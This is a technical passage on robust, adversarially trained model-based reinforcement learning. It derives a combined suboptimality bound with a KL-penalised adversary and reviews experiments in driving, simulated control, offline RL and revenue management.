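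In *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization*, Tumay, Huang and colleagues (2026) explicitly include such an error in their assumptions. Their method has no adversary. It subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward when the predicted next state and the action are a rare combination in the data. They assume that the model's error is at most a multiple of this penalty plus a constant ε_approx, for the error that remains even where data are plentiful. Separate terms cover errors in the estimated density and in the learned reward. Because the penalty has a fixed maximum, the assumption also bounds the model's error where there are no data, and the data cannot confirm that bound.

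## How far can the learned policy be from the best one in total?

A policy trained in the regularised game can fall short of the best policy in the true environment because training may stop before it reaches an equilibrium, the regularisers change the game, and the learned model P̂ differs from the true kernel P°. The bound below combines the separate bounds on these errors from earlier sections, and does not come from any single paper.

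### The combined bound

Suppose the states and actions are finite in number, and the rewards are known, lie between 0 and R_max, and depend only on the current state and action. As before, the policy player receives an entropy bonus with weight τ, and the adversary is penalized by λ·KL(P‖P̂) at every state-action pair the process visits. Suppose also that P° is among the kernels the adversary may choose, and that KL(P°‖P̂) is at most ε_m at every state-action pair.

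Let π be the trained policy, ε_opt the equilibrium gap of the trained pair in the regularised game, and π\* the best policy in the true environment. Let B = γR_max/(1 − γ), the most by which the discounted values of two next states can differ. Then

J(π\*, P°) − J(π, P°) ≤ ε_opt + τ log|A|/(1 − γ) + [B²/(8λ) + B√(ε_m/2) + λε_m]/(1 − γ).

The first term is the optimisation error, and the second is the suboptimality caused by the entropy bonus. The bracket is the model's contribution per step. Its terms are B²/(8λ), the most harm the adversary can do to π\* net of its penalty; B√(ε_m/2), the effect of the model's error on π\*; and λε_m, the penalty for choosing the true kernel.

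### The proof

Let L_τ(π, P) be the regularised return and W_τ(π) its minimum over the adversary's kernels. Since P° is one of these kernels, W_τ(π) ≤ L_τ(π, P°). The right-hand side is the true return J(π, P°) plus an entropy bonus of at most τ log|A|/(1 − γ) and a penalty of at most λε_m/(1 − γ). Therefore

J(π, P°) ≥ W_τ(π) − [τ log|A| + λε_m]/(1 − γ).

Next, a policy's worst case is within ε_opt of the best achievable in any zero-sum game, so

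W_τ(π) ≥ W_τ(π\*) − ε_opt.

It remains to compare W_τ(π\*) with J(π\*, P°). Take any kernel P the adversary might choose against π\*. The entropy bonus of π\* is never negative, so we can drop it. By the equation behind the simulation lemma, J(π\*, P°) − J(π\*, P) is a discounted sum over the pairs that π\* visits under P, and each visit contributes at most B·TV(P°, P), where TV is the total variation distance. Write k for KL(P‖P̂) at such a pair. The triangle inequality and Pinsker's inequality give

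B·TV(P°, P) ≤ B·TV(P°, P̂) + B·TV(P̂, P) ≤ B√(ε_m/2) + B√(k/2).

The adversary also pays λk there, which adds to the regularised return. The difference B√(k/2) − λk is largest at k = B²/(8λ²), where it equals B²/(8λ). Summing over all steps,

W_τ(π\*) ≥ J(π\*, P°) − [B²/(8λ) + B√(ε_m/2)]/(1 − γ).

Chaining the three inequalities gives the bound. The argument uses only the gap of the trained pair, so training does not have to reach an exact equilibrium.

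### The best penalty weight

Only B²/(8λ) and λε_m depend on λ, and one falls as the other rises. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at

λ = B/√(8ε_m),

which makes the model part B√(2ε_m)/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9, R_max = 1 and ε_m = 0.0001, B is 9 and the best λ is about 318. Each entry in the table is a term divided by 1 − γ, which puts it in units of return. The highest possible return is 10.

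| λ | Harm by the adversary | Model error for π\* | Penalty at P° | Model part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3.18 | 0.64 | 0.03 | 3.85 |
| 318 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 1.27 |
| 3,180 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 3.18 | 3.85 |

With four actions, an entropy weight of τ = 0.01 adds 0.14. If the equilibrium gap is 0.05, the total at the best λ is 1.46, or about 15% of the highest possible return.

An adversary with λ = 318 is very weak. In the earlier gamble between next states worth 10 and 0, it raises the probability of the bad outcome only from 0.100 to 0.103. *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs* (Zhang, Hu and Li, 2023) proves that playing against a KL-penalised adversary is equivalent to maximising a risk-averse measure of return called entropic risk. In the paper's notation, risk aversion is β = γ/λ, which is only about 0.003 here.

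The best λ also depends on which actions the penalty covers. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) describes a variant that sums the divergences over all actions in a state, including those the policy did not take. The penalty at P° can then reach λ|A|ε_m per step. The same proof gives a best λ that is smaller by a factor of √|A|. With four actions, the model part rises from 1.27 to 1.91.

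### The same guarantee without an adversary

Now remove the adversary and choose the policy with the highest return in P̂. As noted earlier, this policy falls short of the best one by at most twice the largest error in a policy's value. By the simulation lemma and Pinsker's inequality, that is

2B√(ε_m/2)/(1 − γ) = B√(2ε_m)/(1 − γ),

or 1.27 in the worked case, exactly what the best adversary achieves. The tight version of the lemma from Lobel and Parr's *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) lowers it to 1.20.

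This may seem to conflict with the table, where the model part grows when λ is too large, since a very large λ amounts to having no adversary. The growth comes from the proof. We can replace its first step by comparing W_τ(π) with the regularised return in P̂, where the adversary pays nothing, and then using the simulation lemma to move from P̂ to P°. The model part becomes

[B²/(8λ) + 2B√(ε_m/2)]/(1 − γ).

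At λ = 3,180 this bound is 1.30 instead of 3.85, and it falls towards 1.27 as λ grows. It requires only P̂, not P°, to be among the adversary's kernels, so it still holds for a neural-network adversary that cannot reproduce the true environment. It still requires the error of P̂ to be at most ε_m everywhere.

A λ that is too small can lead to a worse policy even when the model is exactly right. In the earlier gamble with λ = 9, the soft minimum is 7.57, while the expected discounted value is 8.10. A policy trained against this adversary would therefore prefer a safe action worth 7.60 to the gamble, losing 0.50 in expected discounted value.

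*On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) proves a similar tie in a simpler setting, a single choice between several actions, each with a fixed number of recorded rewards. It compares three rules, which choose the action with the highest average reward, the highest lower confidence limit or the highest upper confidence limit. All three have the best possible worst-case guarantee, up to a logarithmic factor, and this guarantee depends on how many rewards were recorded for the least-recorded action. Worst-case guarantees alone therefore can't justify choosing the pessimistic rule, which uses the lower limit, over the other two.

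### Where an adversary helps

The case for an adversary depends on the model being more accurate for some actions than for others. Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions, each of which earns 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The data contain 10,000 trials of a₁, with a success rate of 0.6, and ten trials of a₂, with a success rate of 0.8. A standard 95% confidence calculation for both actions together puts the true success rate of a₁ between 0.585 and 0.615, and that of a₂ between 0.33 and 1.

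Planning in the learned model selects a₂. An adversary that can choose any probabilities within these intervals sets them to 0.585 and 0.33, so the max-min policy selects a₁. If the intervals contain the true probabilities, this policy is at most 0.03 worse than always playing a₁, while a₂ could be 0.28 worse.

If the true chance for a₁ is 0.6, the actual losses depend on a₂:

| True chance for a₂ | Best action | Loss from planning in P̂ | Loss with the adversary |
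|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | a₁ | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.9 | a₂ | 0 | 0.3 |

The adversary thus provides a guarantee relative to policies that the data cover well, but not when the best action has few records. Likewise, Xiao and colleagues' bound for the pessimistic rule, compared with any given action, contains only the estimation error for that action, while their bound for the rule that picks the highest average also contains the largest error among the worse actions. In *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, Uehara and Sun (2021) prove the sequential counterpart, in which only the model's error along the comparison policy matters.

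To measure how often this favours pessimism, Xiao and colleagues suppose that a random subset of the actions has unlimited data and the rest have one record each. With ten actions, five of which have unlimited data, the pessimistic rule has a better bound than the optimistic one in at least 99.6% of cases. With two actions, the proven minimum is only 50%. The same argument applies when the pessimistic rule is compared with the rule that picks the action with the highest average.

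A single λ cannot produce the benefit in the two-action example. Against a KL-penalised adversary, an action with estimated success chance p̂ is worth

−λ log(1 − p̂ + p̂e^(−1/λ)),

which increases with p̂ for every λ. With the same λ for both actions, a₂ therefore always wins. With λ = 0.4, for instance, a₂ is worth 0.53 and a₁ only 0.32. The penalty has to be heavier where data are plentiful. Raising λ to 100 for a₁ alone makes it worth 0.60, and the policy then picks a₁. The combined bound, with one λ and one ε_m for all pairs, cannot show this gain. The constraint that Rigter and colleagues use already has some of this unevenness, since it gives little weight to rarely recorded pairs.

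### When the worst case is the goal

If the target problem is the penalised game itself, with P̂ as its centre and λ fixed in advance, the model part of the bound disappears, because the policy no longer has to do well in one particular unknown environment. The shortfall is then at most ε_opt + τ log|A|/(1 − γ), which is 0.19 in the worked case instead of 1.46.

But then we can no longer tune λ, because changing it changes what counts as a good policy. The shortfalls of two policies trained with different λ can be compared only if both are measured in the same game. The same goes for the radius of an uncertainty set. *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (2022) treats the radius as given, to represent the difference between a simulator and reality, and leaves adaptive tuning to future work. Wang and colleagues likewise judge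 a firm's policy by the revenue it can guarantee against a stated set of customer requests, and suggest narrowing that set with past request frequencies, forecasts or business rules.

Planning in P̂ without an adversary also gives a worst-case guarantee. Suppose the set contains every kernel within a divergence ρ of P̂ at each state-action pair. The planner's policy has at least as high a return in P̂ as the max-min policy, and it loses at most B√(ρ/2)/(1 − γ) when the kernel changes from P̂ to the worst one in the set. Its worst-case return is therefore at most that far below the return of an exact max-min policy, which has the best possible worst case. For ρ = 0.0001, this bound is 0.64.

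More computation does not remove this difference. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) runs an ordinary planner and a robust one on three small models and scores each policy by its worst-case average reward per step. The robust planner reaches the best possible scores of 0, −0.075 and 0.4. The ordinary planner ends at −2, −1 and 0.1, because it optimises its policy for a reference model whose good outcomes are less reliable in the worst case.

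### How loose is the bound?

In the three-state example with γ = 0.9, suppose the learned p is just above 0.5 and the true p is 0.493, so ε_m is about 0.0001. Planning in the model then picks a₁ although a₂ is better, and the policy falls short of the best one by 0.067. This is the largest shortfall for any pair of learned and true p near one half with this divergence. The model part of the bound is 1.27, about 19 times the actual shortfall.

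Most of that factor comes from B. The bound allows discounted next values to differ by 9, but in this example they differ by only 0.9, which accounts for a factor of 10. The remaining factor of 1.9 arises because the process visits s₀ only every second step, while the bound assumes an error at every step. The proof uses B only as a limit on how much the discounted true values of π\* differ between states. If we know from the structure of the problem that this limit is 0.9, the best λ falls to 32 and the model part to 0.13.

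Pinsker's inequality makes the bound even looser when the errors concern rare events. In the earlier example, the process earns 1 per step and never stops in reality, but has some chance of falling into a dead state in the model. A divergence of 0.0001 allows a falling probability of only about 0.0001 per step, which lowers the predicted return by 0.009. Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation distance by 0.007, and the simulation lemma then gives an error bound of 0.64.

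The bound is uninformative once it exceeds the largest possible return. With γ = 0.9, the model part alone exceeds that return when ε_m is above about 0.006. If p is 0.6 in the model and 0.3 in reality, ε_m is 0.18 and the model part is 55, while the actual shortfall is 1.89. The bound is even looser for longer horizons. With γ = 0.99 and ε_m = 0.0001, the model part is 140, while the largest possible return is 100.

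Wang, Xiong and Zou (2023), in *Achieving the Asymptotically Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning*, show that part of this dependence on the horizon is avoidable. They first build an uncertainty set large enough to contain P° with high probability. To come within ε of a policy that the data cover, this method needs a number of samples that grows as S²/[ε²(1 − γ)⁴], where S is the number of states. They then use a smaller set that may exclude P°, which reduces the requirement to S/[ε²(1 − γ)³] for large datasets. With 100 states and γ = 0.9, the first method needs 1,000 times as many samples as the second, ignoring constants and logarithms.

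The smaller set is enough because the worst-case value only has to lie below the true value, or nearly so. The first step of the proof above uses the fact that P° is in the set to establish this. Requiring the set to contain the whole kernel is a convenient way to ensure it, but makes the set larger than necessary.

### Which terms can be measured?

The entropy term depends only on τ, γ and the number of actions, so it can be calculated before training. After training, using the policy's actual entropy instead of the maximum can make the term smaller. For example, if the policy takes one of four actions 97% of the time and each of the others 1% in every state, its entropy is 0.17 instead of the maximum of 1.39, and the term falls from 0.14 to 0.02.

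For large problems, training fresh opponents gives only an estimate of the equilibrium gap, which, as explained earlier, tends to be too low.

The model error ε_m is the hardest to measure because it is a maximum over all state-action pairs, including those with no data. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) contrasts this uniform error with the average error over the data. The average is easier to estimate, but a bound based on it needs another term for how far the policy departs from the one that collected the data.

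Even the average divergence can't be determined from the usual test score alone. That score, the average of −log P̂ on new transitions, equals the average divergence plus the entropy of the true environment, which is usually unknown. For an event with two outcomes, a score of 0.70 could come from an almost perfect model of a fair coin, whose entropy is 0.69, or from a bad model of something more predictable.

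If a simulator can sample any state-action pair repeatedly, we can at least estimate how much data a small ε_m requires. For a pair with m possible next states, all reasonably likely, the expected divergence after n samples is roughly (m − 1)/(2n). Reducing it to 0.0001 takes about 5,000 samples with two possible next states and 45,000 with ten. Keeping the maximum divergence over many pairs below 0.0001 takes more samples per pair.

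Without ε_m, the formula for the best λ can't be used directly. For robots that plan with learned models, *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) chooses the size of the uncertainty set by conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to find a threshold that covers a chosen share of new cases. This limits how often the set misses on data like the held-out data, but it doesn't bound the error at every pair. Tumay and colleagues derive their penalty weight from constants in their assumptions, but in practice select it from a short list by running 100 episodes in the simulated test environment.

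Testing the trained policy in the true environment also tightens the guarantee, because it measures J(π, P°) directly. Only the return of π\* is then unknown, and it exceeds the highest return available in P̂ by at most B√(ε_m/2)/(1 − γ). Suppose the best policy in the model has a predicted return of 8.0, the trained policy has a return of 7.8 in trials, and ε_m = 0.0001. The trained policy's return is then at most 0.2 + 0.64 = 0.84 below that of π\*, apart from sampling error in the trials.

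## What have experiments shown?

In most experiments, researchers train one policy against an adversary and another without one, then compare their rewards under changed conditions. The adversarially trained policy usually gets a higher reward. The reason is less clear, because few experiments separate the effects of the adversary's strength, incomplete optimisation and error in the learned model.

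### Training with and without an adversary

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* reports the broadest comparison, which tests its self-driving method, ADV-0. It trains policies with six reinforcement learning algorithms, using five random seeds each, in several kinds of simulated traffic on road scenes taken from recordings of real traffic. One adversary is a hand-written heuristic, and another, CAT, is an earlier method that looks for likely collisions. One version of ADV-0 picks harmful trajectories from a fixed traffic generator, while the other also keeps training the generator against the current driving policy. The paper then tests every policy in the recorded traffic and against four kinds of attack.

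| Traffic during training | Crash rate in recorded traffic | Average crash rate, all five tests | Average return, all five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded only | 20.9% | 32.0% | 38.7 |
| Heuristic attacks | 20.1% | 28.7% | 40.1 |
| CAT | 18.3% | 27.9% | 42.3 |
| ADV-0, fixed generator | 16.7% | 25.8% | 42.7 |
| ADV-0, learning generator | 15.9% | 24.0% | 46.1 |

Each entry averages 30 runs. The paper also tested most of these policies on recordings of rare events unseen in training, such as near-collisions and hard braking. Policies trained on recorded traffic alone again did worst. Those from ADV-0's learning version had the fewest near misses and the smoothest control. When the other traffic did not react to the car, though, policies trained on heuristic attacks had a slightly longer time to collision. With traffic that reacts to the car, the shortest time to collision averaged 0.99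 seconds for ADV-0's policies and 0.59 seconds for policies trained on recorded traffic alone.

*Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2025) makes a cleaner comparison, because its method, AD-RRL, adds an adversary to an earlier method, PolyGRAD. Both methods learn a diffusion model, which refines random noise step by step into a whole sequence of states and actions. The policy trains on these artificial sequences. In AD-RRL, each refinement step also shifts the states in the direction that lowers the predicted return. The goal is a policy with a high average return over the worst fraction α of sequences. For α = 0.1, this amounts to letting the adversary make any sequence up to ten times as likely as it is in the model.

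Foffano and colleagues trained agents on five simulated control tasks for 1.5 million steps with standard physics, then tested them with different masses, friction, gravity or motor strength. AD-RRL achieved higher returns than PolyGRAD and five other methods in most of the changed environments, though in some tasks its return fell sharply at extreme settings. They suspect that the model rarely generates the sequences that such different physics would produce. This adversary, like the exponential tilt, can only reweight sequences the model can generate.

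The comparisons with domain randomisation and M2TD3 are hard to interpret because both methods normally train on varied physics, but Foffano and colleagues state that all agents trained with fixed physics.

In both papers, adversarial training often helped even under standard conditions. On Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, AD-RRL returned 4,358 with standard physics and PolyGRAD 3,489. The standard errors are 187 and 457, so chance may account for part of the difference. Robustness can't explain it, because training for robustness doesn't raise the best possible return under standard physics. If the difference is real, PolyGRAD's training stopped at least 20% short of that return. The adversary may therefore have helped partly by supplying harder and more varied training data. The driving results also suggest this, since the learning generator narrowed the gap between training and test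 performance.

### Learning from recorded data

When the policy must learn from a fixed dataset, an adversary does not guarantee robustness. Chen and colleagues tested their method, ROMBRL, on twelve tasks from D4RL, a standard collection of datasets from simulated robots. After training, they added random noise to each change of state, with a standard deviation of 5% of that change. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert. The table shows their average scores for each data source, with three seeds per task.

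| Source of the data | ROMBRL | MOBILE | CQL | RAMBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 30.8 | 26.7 | 10.2 | 25.2 |
| Partly trained policy | 86.5 | 78.1 | 59.5 | 54.5 |
| Training history of that policy | 89.9 | 85.9 | 70.7 | 81.4 |
| Partly trained and expert policies | 103.8 | 92.1 | 102.4 | 62.1 |
| All twelve tasks | 77.7 | 70.7 | 60.7 | 55.8 |

ROMBRL and RAMBO both train against an adversarial environment model. MOBILE also learns a model, but it penalises uncertain predictions instead of using an adversary. CQL has no environment model. RAMBO, from 2022, ranked fifth of the nine methods in the full comparison, behind later methods with and without an adversary. Chen and colleagues did not include ARMOR, whose adversary tries to reduce only the policy's improvement over a reference policy, so their results do not show how that approach would perform under the same noise.

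On the nine tasks without purely random data, MOBILE scored 95.9 in the noiseless environments and ROMBRL scored 92.8. With noise, MOBILE's score fell to 85.3, while ROMBRL's was nearly unchanged at 93.4. RAMBO's score fell from 82.7 to 66.0, and CQL's fell only from 80.4 to 77.5. But the noiseless scores of the older methods come from a public repository, so part of each drop may reflect differences between training runs. Two of the Walker tasks also account for about 60% of ROMBRL's total lead over RAMBO.

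The scores fit the earlier point about coverage. A dataset collected by a random policy has little data on the states a good policy would visit, and all four methods did badly with it. The pattern also holds for MOBILE and CQL, so it is not evidence for the adversary in particular.

Chen and colleagues also trained controllers for a tokamak, a device that confines hot plasma for nuclear fusion. The three tasks were to make the plasma's rotation, density and a measure of its pressure follow targets. The dataset had 111,305 transitions, and the test environment was a learned model of a real device in San Diego. ROMBRL's average tracking error was 47, compared with 68 for CQL, 156 for MOBILE and 168 for RAMBO. Most of RAMBO's error came from the rotation task, where its average was 300 with a standard deviation of 261 across three seeds.

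With only three runs per method, the size of these differences is uncertain. Chen and colleagues use Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by a typical standard deviation, and treat a value of 2 or more as statistically significant. With this many runs, an ordinary t-test at the 5% level requires a d of at least about 2.3. On the tokamak tasks, d is only 1.9 for the comparison with RAMBO.

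### When the worst case can be computed

Tests with random noise or changed physics don't measure the worst case. Wang and colleagues could compute the real worst case for two small problems by working backwards from the last period. In the first, a shop has nine periods to sell three units of a product priced at 10 and six units of one priced at 4, and the adversary can send three types of customer. In the second, a firm divides limited capacity among requests. They also trained on larger versions with ten products or ten resources, where they could only estimate the worst case by training new adversaries.

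| Problem | Best possible guarantee | Tabular policy | Neural policy | Standard rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small shop | 41.25 | 41.21 | 40.22 | 38.57 |
| Small capacity problem | 20.00 | 19.99 | 19.79 | 15.00 |
| Large shop | Unknown | Not run | 6.43 | 6.22 |
| Large capacity problem | Unknown | Not run | 205 | 121 |

The shop's standard rule, Inventory Balancing, lowers the value it assigns to a product as its stock runs low. At first it offers only the expensive product. The adversary responds by sending customers who prefer the cheap one, and they either buy a scarce expensive unit or leave. It then sends customers who want the expensive product. The learned policy offers the cheap product from the start, which leaves 21% of the expensive stock at the start of period six, compared with 7% under the standard rule.

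This protection can reduce revenue when customers don't react to the stock. Wang and colleagues also tested fixed sequences of requests and divided each policy's revenue by the most anyone could have earned knowing the sequence in advance. The learned policies' lowest ratio was higher in five of six comparisons, but lower in the large capacity problem, at 0.41 against 0.45.

The standard rules are fixed formulas, so the advantage in the table could come partly from learning the details of each problem. A comparison with a policy trained on randomly chosen requests would have tested the adversary better.

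### How strong should the adversary be?

ADV-0 directly tests the effect of the penalty weight λ. For each scene, the method picks one of several generated trajectories with probability proportional to exp(−estimated return/λ). Driving performance was best at λ = 0.1 and worse near zero and at 5. According to the paper, a very strong adversary (λ near zero) overwhelms the driver early in training, while a very weak one (λ = 5) adds little more than random variation.

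The sampling formula makes this result puzzling. When training the generator, ADV-0 compares only trajectories whose estimated returns differ by more than 5, and such pairs occur regularly. At λ = 0.1, a difference of 5 makes the more harmful trajectory e⁵⁰ times as likely to be sampled. Unless the method rescales the returns before sampling, sampling at λ = 0.1 already picks the worst candidate almost every time and should behave much like sampling with λ near zero. At λ = 5, the same difference makes the more harmful trajectory only 2.7 times as likely, so the loss of performance at that setting is easier to explain.

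Even at its strongest, this adversary is far from the worst possible. In a separate test, a trained policy collided in 17% of scenes with recorded traffic. Picking harmful trajectories from the unmodified generator raised this to 36%, and training the generator raised it to 41%. The heuristic attack caused collisions in 70% of scenes and cut the policy's return to 24.9, compared with 39.1 under ADV-0. ADV-0 is designed to keep its traffic close to recorded behaviour, so the test measures robustness to plausible attacks and is weak evidence of the lowest return that any traffic could cause.

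For a hard limit on the adversary, Chen and colleagues report that the best radius depends on the size of the disturbance at test time. This fits the theory, since the set has to be large enough to cover the change. Tuning the radius on the test disturbance therefore uses information that would be unknown in real use.

The main experiments in these papers do not vary the policy's entropy weight, so they provide no direct evidence on the τ log|A|/(1 − γ) term in the combined bound.

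### How much does optimisation error matter?

ADV-0's two versions also allow a rough check of the equilibrium gap. The table gives the average return of each kind of policy against each kind of adversary.

| Policy trained against | Return against fixed generator | Return against learning generator |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed generator | 41.03 | 39.01 |
| Learning generator | 44.60 | 43.47 |

The following comparison ignores the penalty on the adversary and treats each average as the return of a single pair. When both players use the fixed generator's version, the policy player could gain 3.57 by switching to the learning generator's version and the adversary could gain 2.02, so the equilibrium gap is at least 5.59. When both use the learning generator's version, neither gains by switching back, so this pair is an equilibrium of the two-by-two game. Its gap in the full game, where both players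 have many other choices, is unknown.

ADV-0's quick geometric estimate of the driver's return also makes the adversary's choices inexact. In a check with 12,800 full simulations, the driver's return was 29.9 under the attacks chosen using this estimate and 27.6 under the most harmful candidates. Better estimates could therefore have let the adversary lower the return by at least another 2.3.

A more accurate adversary would have helped the driver little. When the adversary used full simulations during training, the driver's final return rose only from 46.1 to 46.3, and its crash rate fell from 24.0% to 23.7%. A much cruder estimate, which considered only collisions, lowered the return to 42.8 and raised the crash rate to 27.0%. For training, the adversary apparently needs only to rank attacks roughly correctly rather than find the exact best response, although certifying a policy's worst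 case is more demanding.

On one Walker task, Chen and colleagues compared three ways for the policy to account for the adversary's response. The first alternates between updating the policy and the adversarial model, as RAMBO does. The second adds a correction for the model's response, which Rajeswaran and colleagues dropped from their 2020 game, and it improved the return only slightly. The third also accounts for changes in the penalty weight λ, and it improved the return much more.

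They conclude that the policy must anticipate how the limit on the adversary will bind. But the third update also adjusts λ during training, while the first two keep it fixed, so the improvement could come from a better λ rather than from the correction. Testing alternating updates with an adjustable λ would separate the two explanations.

### Have the bounds been tested?

Only one of these papers reports equilibrium gaps among its main results, and none compares a suboptimality bound with the shortfall it observed.

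| Experiment | Conditions at test time | Equilibrium gap | Bound compared with shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, small problems | Exact worst case | Exact for tables, estimated for networks | No |
| Wang and colleagues, large problems | Five newly trained adversaries | Estimated | No |
| ADV-0 | Recorded traffic and four attacks | Not reported | No |
| AD-RRL (Foffano and colleagues) | Changed physics | Not reported | No such bound |
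| ROMBRL (Chen and colleagues) | Random noise | Not reported | No |

Even where the gap is available, it is not an independent test of training, because Wang and colleagues selected checkpoints at which their measures of the gap were at most 1%. A small reported gap is therefore partly a result of that selection.

Their small problems would still allow a direct test of the bound. With an entropy weight of α for each player, the regularisation part of the bound is αH log(AB), which is 22.4α for the small shop and 13.2α for the small capacity problem. The tabular policies fell short of the best guarantee by 0.041 and 0.013. If α were 0.01, the bounds would be 0.22 and 0.13, or about 5 and 10 times the observed shortfalls. Repeating the training with several values of α would show whether the shortfall grows in proportion to α, as the bound does.

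The other bounds are too loose for these experiments to test. For example, ADV-0 gives a lower bound on the return in real traffic, equal to the return against the adversary minus a divergence term. The learning version's return was 49.6 in recorded traffic and 44.6 against the fixed generator's attacks, so the inequality would hold even without the divergence term. With γ = 0.99 and a largest possible value of 50, that term is below 5 only if the divergence is below about 0.0000005.

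ROMBRL's bound is also too loose to be informative on the tokamak dataset. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, no return can exceed 100, but the bound at 95% confidence is about 760, even under the favourable assumptions of perfect coverage, a radius of zero, a single candidate model and a constant of 1.

The model-error term remains untested for a different reason. Changing a robot's mass or adding noise makes the real environment differ more from the learned model, but Foffano and colleagues describe the change by its physical size, and Chen and colleagues by the standard deviation of the noise. The bound depends on the resulting divergence ε_m, which neither group reports, so their measured losses cannot be compared with the bound.
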